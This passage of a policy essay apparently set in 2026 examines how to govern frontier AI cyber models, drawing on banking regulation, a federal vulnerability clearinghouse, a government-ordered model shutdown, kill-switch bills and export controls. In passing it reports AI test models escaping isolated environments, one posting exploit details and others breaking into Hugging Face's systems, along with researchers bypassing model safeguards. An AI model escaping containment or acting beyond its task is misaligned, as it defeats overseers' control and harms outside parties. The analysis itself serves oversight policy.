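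Money can be a buffer too. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and promise to contribute to a shared fund of more than $10 billion if any reactor has a serious accident. AI developers could do the same, which would give each of them a reason to worry about the least careful member. But a fund would compensate victims only after the damage, and it could not reverse an epidemic.

Banks also have decades of records to base their risk weights on. If 50 out of 10,000 mortgages default in a typical year, a regulator can estimate the risk of the next 10,000. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, so nobody knows how much safer a model is after 1,000 weighted hours than after 500. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and the thresholds as illustrative, and the results depend heavily on both. In the worked example, the laboratory's own staff did 1,200 hours of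 testing. If their independence were scored at 0.65 instead of 0.3, Model X would have 1,008 weighted hours and would pass without any new testing.

A laboratory could also reach the required 1,000 hours using only its own staff. Model X is 412 weighted hours short. At a weight of 0.3, closing that gap would take about 1,370 more hours, less than a year's work for one person. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests. A simpler safeguard would be a minimum number of independent testing hours.

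Banks manipulate their risk weights too, by choosing favourable assumptions in their own models. The Basel Committee responded by making banks also calculate their risk-weighted assets by a standard method and use a figure of at least 72.5 percent of the standard result. If the example bank claimed that its risk-weighted assets were only €25 billion, the rules would raise the figure to about €32.6 billion. Mehta wants similar standard tables for autonomy and reach, and wants laboratories to publish both their own score and the standard one. The weakness is that a laboratory could underestimate its risks without anyone noticing until a disaster, whereas a bank that does so eventually suffers losses that reveal the error.

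Mehta acknowledges most of this and adds two more differences. A bank's trading partners charge it more when it looks risky, but no market does this continuously for AI laboratories. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody can supply safety in an emergency after a dangerous model has spread. Mehta considers the objection that ratios and tiers would give false assurance when the conditions behind them are missing, and replies that pilot exercises should test and correct the measures before anyone relies on them. That is a fair answer for a pilot. Until there are results, a regulator could sensibly use the measures to decide which laboratories to question first, but should not treat a passing score as evidence that a model is safe.

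### How the scheme could go wrong

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail, with remedies for each:

| Failure | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Laboratories shape the rules through lobbying and by hiring former officials | Waiting periods before officials join laboratories; disclosure of private meetings; technical experts inside government |
| The coordinator uses its power for surveillance, to demand backdoors or to punish laboratories | Legal limits on using the data; collecting as little as possible; an oversight board; review by courts; expiry dates |
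| Only large laboratories can afford to comply | Lighter duties for less capable models; grants; free compliance software |
| Some countries do not take part | Shared minimum standards; mutual recognition; links to export controls |
| Rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Regular cost-benefit reviews; covering only frontier projects and major computing suppliers |
| Laboratories rush to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply, or hide that they have passed it | Gradual increases; developers' help in setting thresholds; audits and penalties |
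| Laboratories improve their scores without reducing the danger | Standard scoring tables; two published scores; outside audits |

Some of these remedies conflict. Letting developers help set thresholds may make them more willing to comply, but it also lets them influence the rules. Collecting as little data as possible protects laboratories from an abusive government, but an auditor who suspects a laboratory of understating its agent's autonomy will want more data. Mehta describes abuse by the coordinator as a basic limitation of any central scheme, including this one, and argues for building legal limits into the pilot because a later, less benign government could inherit the reporting system.

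### What bank cyber exercises assume

A normal bank stress test assumes a recession and calculates whether each bank's capital would cover the losses. A cyber exercise mainly tests a bank's procedures and how long they take. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked 109 of them how they would cope with an attack that had got past every defence and knocked out the databases of their core systems. All of them answered questions and supplied documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test and visited them in person.

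The ECB assumed that the attack had succeeded, so it did not have to argue about how likely it was. The same assumption would help with AI, because a hospital can rehearse the loss of its records without first settling whether Mythos could break in. The ECB found that banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. It looked at areas including backups, dependence on outside suppliers and estimates of what an attack would cost. It did not use the results directly to raise capital requirements.

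However, each bank answered separately. If fifty banks all planned to call the same security firm on the first morning, each plan would look sensible on its own, even if the firm could not help them all at once. A paper exercise can also miss weaknesses that a real attacker would find, so EU law requires the more important financial firms to let hired testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years.

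In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test, which starts with a loss and works back to a possible cause. Each of 110 banks had to describe a geopolitical event that could cut its capital by at least 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which would be €1.35 billion for the example bank. This makes banks search for their own weak points, including ones their supervisor has not thought of, but the answers are harder to compare or add up because every bank may choose a different event. The exercise covered geopolitical risk in general, not AI specifically, but the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline shows that the loss of an AI supplier can be a geopolitical event.

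### A joint test for developers and their users

No bank can test on its own what would happen if an attack coincided with the loss of a defensive model. A joint test could include a developer, the cloud company that runs its model, a security vendor, a hospital group, a payment network and their regulators.

The test might begin at 9 a.m., when the developer notices that someone is using a stolen account to write attacks on software that both the hospitals and the payment network run. At 10 a.m. the developer suspends its cyber model for everyone, because it cannot tell which other accounts the thief has. The hospitals then lose the tool they were using to detect intruders, at a time when an intrusion is likely.

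The organisers would record when each participant learned what it needed to know. Suppose the developer notices the theft at nine in the morning and tells the government at noon, but the hospitals don't hear until five, eight hours after the theft was noticed. Adrian and colleagues cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. In the fastest cases, they took seconds. The hospitals would therefore need defences that can contain the attack without a warning.

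The test should also show whether replacement suppliers could serve everyone who tried to switch. It should include a small hospital with no security team, since a test of only well-prepared volunteers would be too reassuring. It could use the four measures from Mehta's proposed exercises: how long the coordinator takes to sort a report, how many users adopt the recommended protection, how long the intruder stays undetected and how good the shared information is.

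EU law already provides part of the legal basis by letting several financial firms share one live test of a common supplier. Extending that to hospitals and AI developers would probably need new rules. Meanwhile, a regulator could run a reverse stress test on paper, asking the developer what would make it withdraw the model for a week and each user how long it could safely operate without the model.

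### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of models before release, also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones are real and help prioritise and distribute the fixes. The administration launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

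Mehta calls the companies and researchers who discover flaws, often with AI, "finders". They send reports to an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and ranks the rest. A team of industry and government engineers then works on the most urgent flaws, according to an official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official added that models such as Mythos would help look for flaws. At launch, the clearinghouse was still building a way to share its findings without leaking them.

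Unlike Mehta's scheme, Gold Eagle handles only software flaws, so a report that a laboratory's agent had escaped from a test would not belong there. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that companies should keep reporting actual attacks through the existing channels.

Little is public about what Gold Eagle has done since July. At launch, the White House (2026) said the programme had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much the programme would achieve. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, told the publication that the government should record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." She seems right, since the number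 of published flaws was already rising quickly before Gold Eagle existed.

The experts saw the least need for help with finding and confirming flaws, because researchers around the world will keep scanning software and security teams have become better at telling real flaws from false alarms. The experts saw more value in telling software makers which flaws to fix first and power companies or hospitals what to do when no fix exists yet. The backlog of unfixed reports from Anthropic's open-source scans supports this view. Moussouris's company, Luta Security, has also criticized disclosure schemes that lack the capacity to process reports.

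Gold Eagle may itself lack that capacity. Moussouris said the Carnegie Mellon team did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Speed matters because fixes arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, according to a March estimate by the security company Mandiant. A warning issued before a fix is available has to include a temporary protection, such as switching off the affected feature.

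A central store of unrepaired flaws is also a target for spies and criminals. Some critics would rather rely on existing bodies. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that the private sector was already doing the work well and that the government should restore CISA's staff. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have started their own coordination projects. Several smaller stores would limit what one break-in could reveal, but a software maker might then get duplicate reports of the same flaw.

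### Why companies hesitate to report

Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it receives only what companies choose to share. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The Treasury's role adds to this worry because it houses the office that supervises national banks.

A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives companies some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share certain information about threats and defences. The official quoted by The Record said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing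 law through defense authorization*).

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots are candid with NASA partly because it does not regulate them. Carnegie Mellon could collect similarly candid reports from banks if the law barred it from giving their names to the Treasury.

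AI developers need a similar channel for warning one another. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February to break into devices protected by weak passwords. Each company may have seen only part of the attack. If the companies had shared what they saw, they might have recognised it sooner.

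Developers could also learn from one another's accidents. Adrian and colleagues report that Mythos Preview escaped from an isolated environment during a test, reached the internet and posted details of an exploit on public websites without being told to. In July, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Under Mehta's scheme, a report of the first escape would have gone to the group on loss of control, which could have asked every other laboratory to check its own test environments. It is impossible to know whether that would have prevented the second escape, but such a check would take little effort.

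Officials have begun to discuss such a channel. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says the president's AI task force met on 12 November to consider standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information. It also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force has not adopted a rule on either, and for now a laboratory that discovers a dangerous weakness in its own model can decide whether to tell its competitors.

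## Cutting off access and planning for its loss

Sometimes another company finds the weakness first. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells Anthropic's models, found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The US government learned of their report and responded with export controls. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone, with no warning to its customers.

### The June shutdown

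Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

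Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

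The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

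Lutnick's first letter gave no reason for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was concerned about a bypass of Fable's safeguards, for which Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. According to Axios, the administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

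Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on sale could do everything Amazon's report had demonstrated. If so, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no test that contradicts it. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more of Fable users' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

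The best public account of the order's legal basis is a letter of 18 June from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood the order to be an "is informed" notice under a regulation on military intelligence. The department uses such a notice to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach a foreign military's intelligence service. Lutnick's mention of "diversion risks" on 26 June fits that reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

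The four members asked what evidence supported a finding about military intelligence, and whether the department had bypassed the public process that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary pause. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios they had, without success. If that is true, it strengthens Conner's case that the government licenses AI models in practice.

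Little is publicly known about how customers coped. Most people using Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or to a competitor the same evening. Security teams that had started working with Mythos 5, including foreign staff at American companies and defenders at partner organisations abroad, lost more. Four days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal in the House of Commons when she asked how ministers would protect their digital plans from decisions made by a foreign government (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

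### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could therefore have broken the rule by answering a question from a Canadian analyst at a hospital in Ohio.

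Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have caught that analyst. Checking passports would have been slow and not quite accurate, because export rules generally don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, whatever passport they hold. Many requests also come from other companies' software, where Anthropic sees the customer's account but not the individual user.

Even a good nationality check would have been risky. Suppose Anthropic had an instant test that recognised 99 percent of foreign nationals, and a million of them tried to use Fable 5 that Saturday. Anthropic would have served 10,000 people it was supposed to refuse. The government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent, so a cautious company would switch the model off.

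Mythos 5 was an easier case. Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used it but didn't know the nationality of everyone on their staff. The letter of 26 June dealt with this by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. If Lutnick had written the first letter that way, the approved organisations need not have lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

Transformer argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well as foreigners, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. The best evidence is an official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which is hard to reconcile with a worry only about foreigners. On this view, better identity checks would not have kept the service running, because officials would have looked for another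 way to stop it.

Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality. These controls are feasible for a restricted model with a few hundred customers, but for a public model they would require identifying every user, even those with routine requests like help with an email, in case the government issues another such order.

### Stopping briefly, under published rules

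American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the day. Exchanges adopted these circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. Investors know beforehand what will trigger a halt and how long it will last, and no one has to argue for trading to resume.

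Suspending trading in one company's stock is a closer parallel to cutting off access to one company's model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days when it thinks investors need protection. In the 1970s it suspended trading in one Canadian company's shares for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

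With that limit, the June order would have expired on 29 June, a day before the government lifted it, so the shutdown might have been just as long. But Anthropic's customers would have known on the first evening how long they might be without the model, and the government would have needed new facts to extend the order.

The hard part is choosing the trigger, because there is no agreed measure of how bad a bypass is, as there is for a fall in an index. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. A government could set and publish a threshold on such a scale. With such a threshold in place in June, Anthropic and the administration would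 probably still have disagreed about the score, but they would have had to say which part they disagreed about. Somebody independent would have to do the scoring, since a high score would lose the developer money and might benefit a competitor.

Published triggers can also backfire. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016, with halts at 5 and 7 percent. As prices neared a limit, investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then dropped it. Someone misusing an AI model might similarly rush to finish once a shutdown looked likely.

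I think a bigger difference is who has to stop. A trading halt stops buyers and sellers together, so nobody gains by carrying on. A model shutdown stops only that model's users, so attackers with another model, or with an exploit they have already written, can carry on while some of their targets have lost a defence. This is a reason to keep AI shutdowns short and narrow, and to plan beforehand what defenders will do during them.

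### Failing without closing

Bank regulators have done a lot of planning for the loss of a major provider. Lehman Brothers had no workable plan for its own failure in 2008, and its customers spent years recovering their assets. Congress then required the largest banks to write resolution plans, also called living wills.

Suppose a bank processes the wages of two million workers. It lists this as a critical function, because those workers would miss rent payments if the service stopped. It then works out what the function depends on, which might include software run by a subsidiary abroad, a dozen specialists and membership of a payment system. Next it identifies a successor, such as another bank that could buy the business or a temporary "bridge bank" run by the authorities. Contracts matter too, because the plan would not work if a software supplier could cancel as soon as the bank failed.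 Finally, the bank and its regulators test the plan.

Authorities like to act on a Friday evening because it gives them a weekend before the bank reopens. In March 2023 the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers could use their accounts as usual on Monday. Lutnick's letter also arrived on a Friday evening, but a hospital's network keeps running over the weekend, when its security team is likely to be smallest.

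Resolution plans have a mixed record. In 2016 American regulators judged the plans of five of the largest banks not credible. Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse in 2023 but arranged its sale to UBS instead, partly because they feared that using the plan would spread the panic. Having a plan doesn't ensure that authorities will use it, but the lists and maps in it are useful either way.

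For AI, the supplier and the user each need a plan. A bank's successor can take over deposits because they are essentially records, but a rival developer would need Mythos's parameters and enough computing power to run it. A developer could arrange for a cloud company to keep its model running if the developer went bankrupt, but a government order to cut off access would bind the cloud company too. Only the government can plan for such an order, by deciding in advance who will be exempt.

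### A plan for a hospital or a water company

Notice changes the limit on replacement time, because an organisation can start switching before it loses the model. It avoids serious harm if

replacement time ≤ notice + longest tolerable disruption

Take a hospital group and a water company that both use the same restricted model, with invented figures:

| Work that relies on the model | Longest tolerable disruption | Time to switch | Notice needed |
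|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the hospitals' network for intruders | 2 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Analysing suspicious files at the hospitals | 2 days | 1 day | None |
| Checking the water company's pump software before updates | 14 days | 21 days | 7 days |

There was no notice in June, so only the file analysis would have been safe. The organisations can reduce the notice they need by switching faster or by making it possible to wait longer. The water company could postpone updates that aren't urgent. The hospitals can't wait as long, so they should keep a second tool connected and use it for real work one day a month, which would help them find problems such as an expired password before an emergency.

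**Fallback models.** Another developer's cyber model is probably the best substitute, provided the hospital already has approval to use it, since everyone else will be applying too after a shutdown. A second American model is a poor fallback for a hospital in Lyon because the US government could bar foreigners from both. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would be weaker, but it would keep working even if a developer were ordered to cut off access. The hospital could also use fallbacks that don't involve AI, such as disconnecting parts of the network or putting more people on the night shift. Many hospitals had to go back to paper in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

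**A protected tier.** The government and the developer could agree in advance on a list of critical defenders who keep access during a shutdown, unless the danger comes from their own accounts. The annex of 26 June was such a tier, but officials put it together two weeks late and without published criteria. A list prepared in advance could include the small vendors that protect many hospitals, and partners abroad. During an emergency, its members might have to accept closer monitoring and lose the ability to use the model to write exploits. But their accounts would be the only ones still working, which would make them attractive targets for thieves. If the model itself were sabotaging its users' systems, the protected tier would have to lose access too.

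**Notice and staged reduction.** If a developer gives every user a day's notice before cutting off access, it also warns whoever is misusing the model. The developer can reduce this problem by cutting access in stages. It would first block the dangerous function for everyone and suspend the suspect accounts. If that failed, it would cut off users it had not vetted, but let hospitals and utilities keep limited access long enough to switch to an alternative. It would end all access as a last step, or immediately if the danger were extreme.

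Fable 5 was well suited to this because it already passed blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic could probably have widened the block that Friday evening to cover nearly all security work, then narrowed it as the new filter improved. Programmers would have complained, but translators and accountants would hardly have noticed. Whether officials would have accepted this is unknown.

### What a shutdown cannot undo

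After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when some American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. An AI developer cannot undo past access in the same way. An exploit that someone has already obtained from a model still works after the developer cuts them off, as does a downloaded open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed one.

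An order to cut off access can't undo the discovery of flaws either, and it can interrupt defenders' repairs. In June, Glasswing's partners still had many flaws to repair. A company that loses the model partway through still has a list of flaws in its software, but one tool fewer for fixing them. If a thief has a copy of the list, the shutdown helps the thief by slowing repairs. This is another reason to let vetted teams finish urgent repairs.

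The developer can't take back a model's output, so it should try to find out who received it. Logs may show which accounts asked for an attack on a particular program, and the developer can then warn the program's maker. The developer should therefore keep the logs when it shuts down the model.

### Proposed emergency powers

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, if the company sold access to them and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, and a company that disobeyed could pay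 up to $20 million a day.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause for a British cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them. MPs from several parties backed the clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), which was among the amendments before the Commons in the debate of 16 June.

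| | June directive | AI Kill Switch Act | British clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials see a risk of foreign military-intelligence use | An incident has occurred, such as loss of control, or unintended behaviour causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | No limit | No limit; safety steps before a restart |
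| Disclosure | Letter to the company | Notice to users where practicable; report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate if possible |
| Court review | Very limited | Federal appeals court | High Court, which can order compensation |

The American bill would probably not have allowed the June order. Researchers had found a bypass, but nobody has reported that it caused an incident, and the bill excludes what happens in structured testing. That exclusion will cause arguments. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the July break-in at Hugging Face in support of the bill, but the OpenAI models responsible were being tested at the time. The bill would presumably apply once the models had left the test environment, though its drafters could say so more clearly.

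Waiting for an incident protects companies from orders based on a hunch, but officials who learned of an imminent attack on the power grid would have to use some other law. The British clause could apply earlier, since it requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a failure poses a catastrophic risk. However, its power applies to data centres, so a minister could probably do little about a model hosted in Virginia that British hospitals use over the internet.

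Neither proposal sets an expiry date for a shutdown, which seems to me their worst omission. Once officials have switched off a dangerous model, they take a personal risk only if they switch it back on. A limit like the SEC's ten days would make them justify a longer shutdown.

The first stage of appeal under the American bill is quick. If the bill had governed the June order, Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration until 14 June, and the secretary would have had five days to answer, with no answer counting as a refusal. The order would have stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could also have gone to the appeals court, but a court working at its normal pace would not have ruled before July. The bill still gives companies better recourse than export law, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies.

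The British clause requires notice only as soon as reasonably practicable after ministers have acted, although Computer Weekly reported that data-centre operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in court. The clause mentions the High Court only for action taken to enforce the rules, such as closing premises, so an operator that simply obeyed a shutdown order might have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

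Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The American bill and the British clause do specify who decides, but they are much vaguer about what should keep running. Under the American bill, officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version, but they would not have to require protection for the infrastructure or a fallback for users. The British clause would make data centres rehearse receiving and carrying out a shutdown order, but it would not make hospitals rehearse working without the AI afterwards.

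## Export controls, allied access and the spread of comparable models

A government can order an American company to switch off its model, but the order doesn't affect a comparable model that people have already downloaded. Restricting access delays the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly other developers catch up. In 2026, Chinese companies caught up on cyber capabilities in about half a year, and they published their models' parameters (weights) for anyone to use.

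### How long a capability stays scarce

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing the release dates of a new open-weight model and a closed model that scores about the same. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and a model can stall on one by losing track of a long plan. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

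Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 165. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, seems to measure the lag by counting back from October, when Epoch AI published the comparison. Comparing release dates, as AISI does, gives a lag of four or five months.

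In the newest measurement, from 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot launched the model in October and published its parameters in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. On one small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for Mythos 5, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

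Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April. An open-weight model came close to it in August, and by November anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview's successor. People therefore waited roughly four to seven months for unrestricted access to the capability, but only two months for access with safeguards, which began when Fable 5 went on sale in June.

The Chinese models have few working safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI got a similar result with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the cyber tasks AISI gave it.

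Meanwhile, the leading models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range that its designers built with no deliberate way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

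### Cheaper computing helps followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why developers behind the leaders can keep catching up without ever overtaking them. Each year a dollar buys more computing power, and better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. They distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

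Suppose chips give twice as much computing per dollar every two years, and better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, as they did for image classifiers. After 18 months, each dollar buys about 6.7 times as much training (1.68 from chips times 4 from algorithms). A model that cost $100 million to train then costs about $15 million, which many more companies can afford. But a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $670 million before. If it also raises its budget, as the largest developers have done, it moves further ahead.

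The leaders' advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Once a model can find every exploitable flaw in a program, a better one has nothing left to find, and followers can catch up. The Zero Energy results suggest that cyber models haven't reached that limit yet. Until they do, the leaders can use their advantage for defence, and they can also run more copies at once. This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

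Their model assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves. On that assumption, a criminal group with a few thousand dollars would wait many years for a model like Mythos Preview. The group could skip that wait if just one well-funded company released the weights of a comparable model. How fast dangerous capabilities spread therefore depends heavily on a few companies' release decisions, as well as on the price of computing.

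### What export controls can reach

Export controls can apply to the chips used to train models, the models' parameters, use of the models over the internet, and foreigners' access to them inside the country. A government can observe some of these much better than others.

| Target | What a government can observe | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales by a few manufacturers, shipments and large installations, though smugglers evade some checks | Controls on sales to China since 2022; since January 2026, case-by-case review for some chips that officials had previously presumed they would refuse |
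| Parameters | Very little, because a copy is only a file | The Trump administration dropped a 2025 rule requiring licences for the most advanced closed models; export law generally leaves out anything already public |
| Use over the internet | Little directly, but developers and cloud companies keep records | The government lifted its June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but can reimpose them |
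| Foreign nationals in the US | Nothing, unless the company checks identities | Sharing controlled technology with them counts as an export |

Parameters are the hardest to control because border officials have no realistic way to stop people from carrying or downloading them across a border. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a large memory stick and takes about 45 minutes to download over a fast office connection.

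Researchers can estimate where chips end up because chips are bulky and expensive and their makers know the first buyer. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers still came within half a year of the frontier. The lag might have been shorter without chip controls, but nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built in that case. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, which matters for a large campaign of attacks even if the model is as good as any other.

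A developer can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to such remote use.

Some restrictions in late 2026 came from requests rather than published rules. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin links this to reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Requests can cover activities that export law doesn't, but foreign customers can't look them up, and developers in other countries can ignore them.

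### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its members to sharing equipment and knowledge. The recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but many other members complain that they have neglected this promise.

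Inspectors can check the promise because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and take large plants to make. They keep accounts of the material much as a shop keeps track of its stock:

unexplained loss = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

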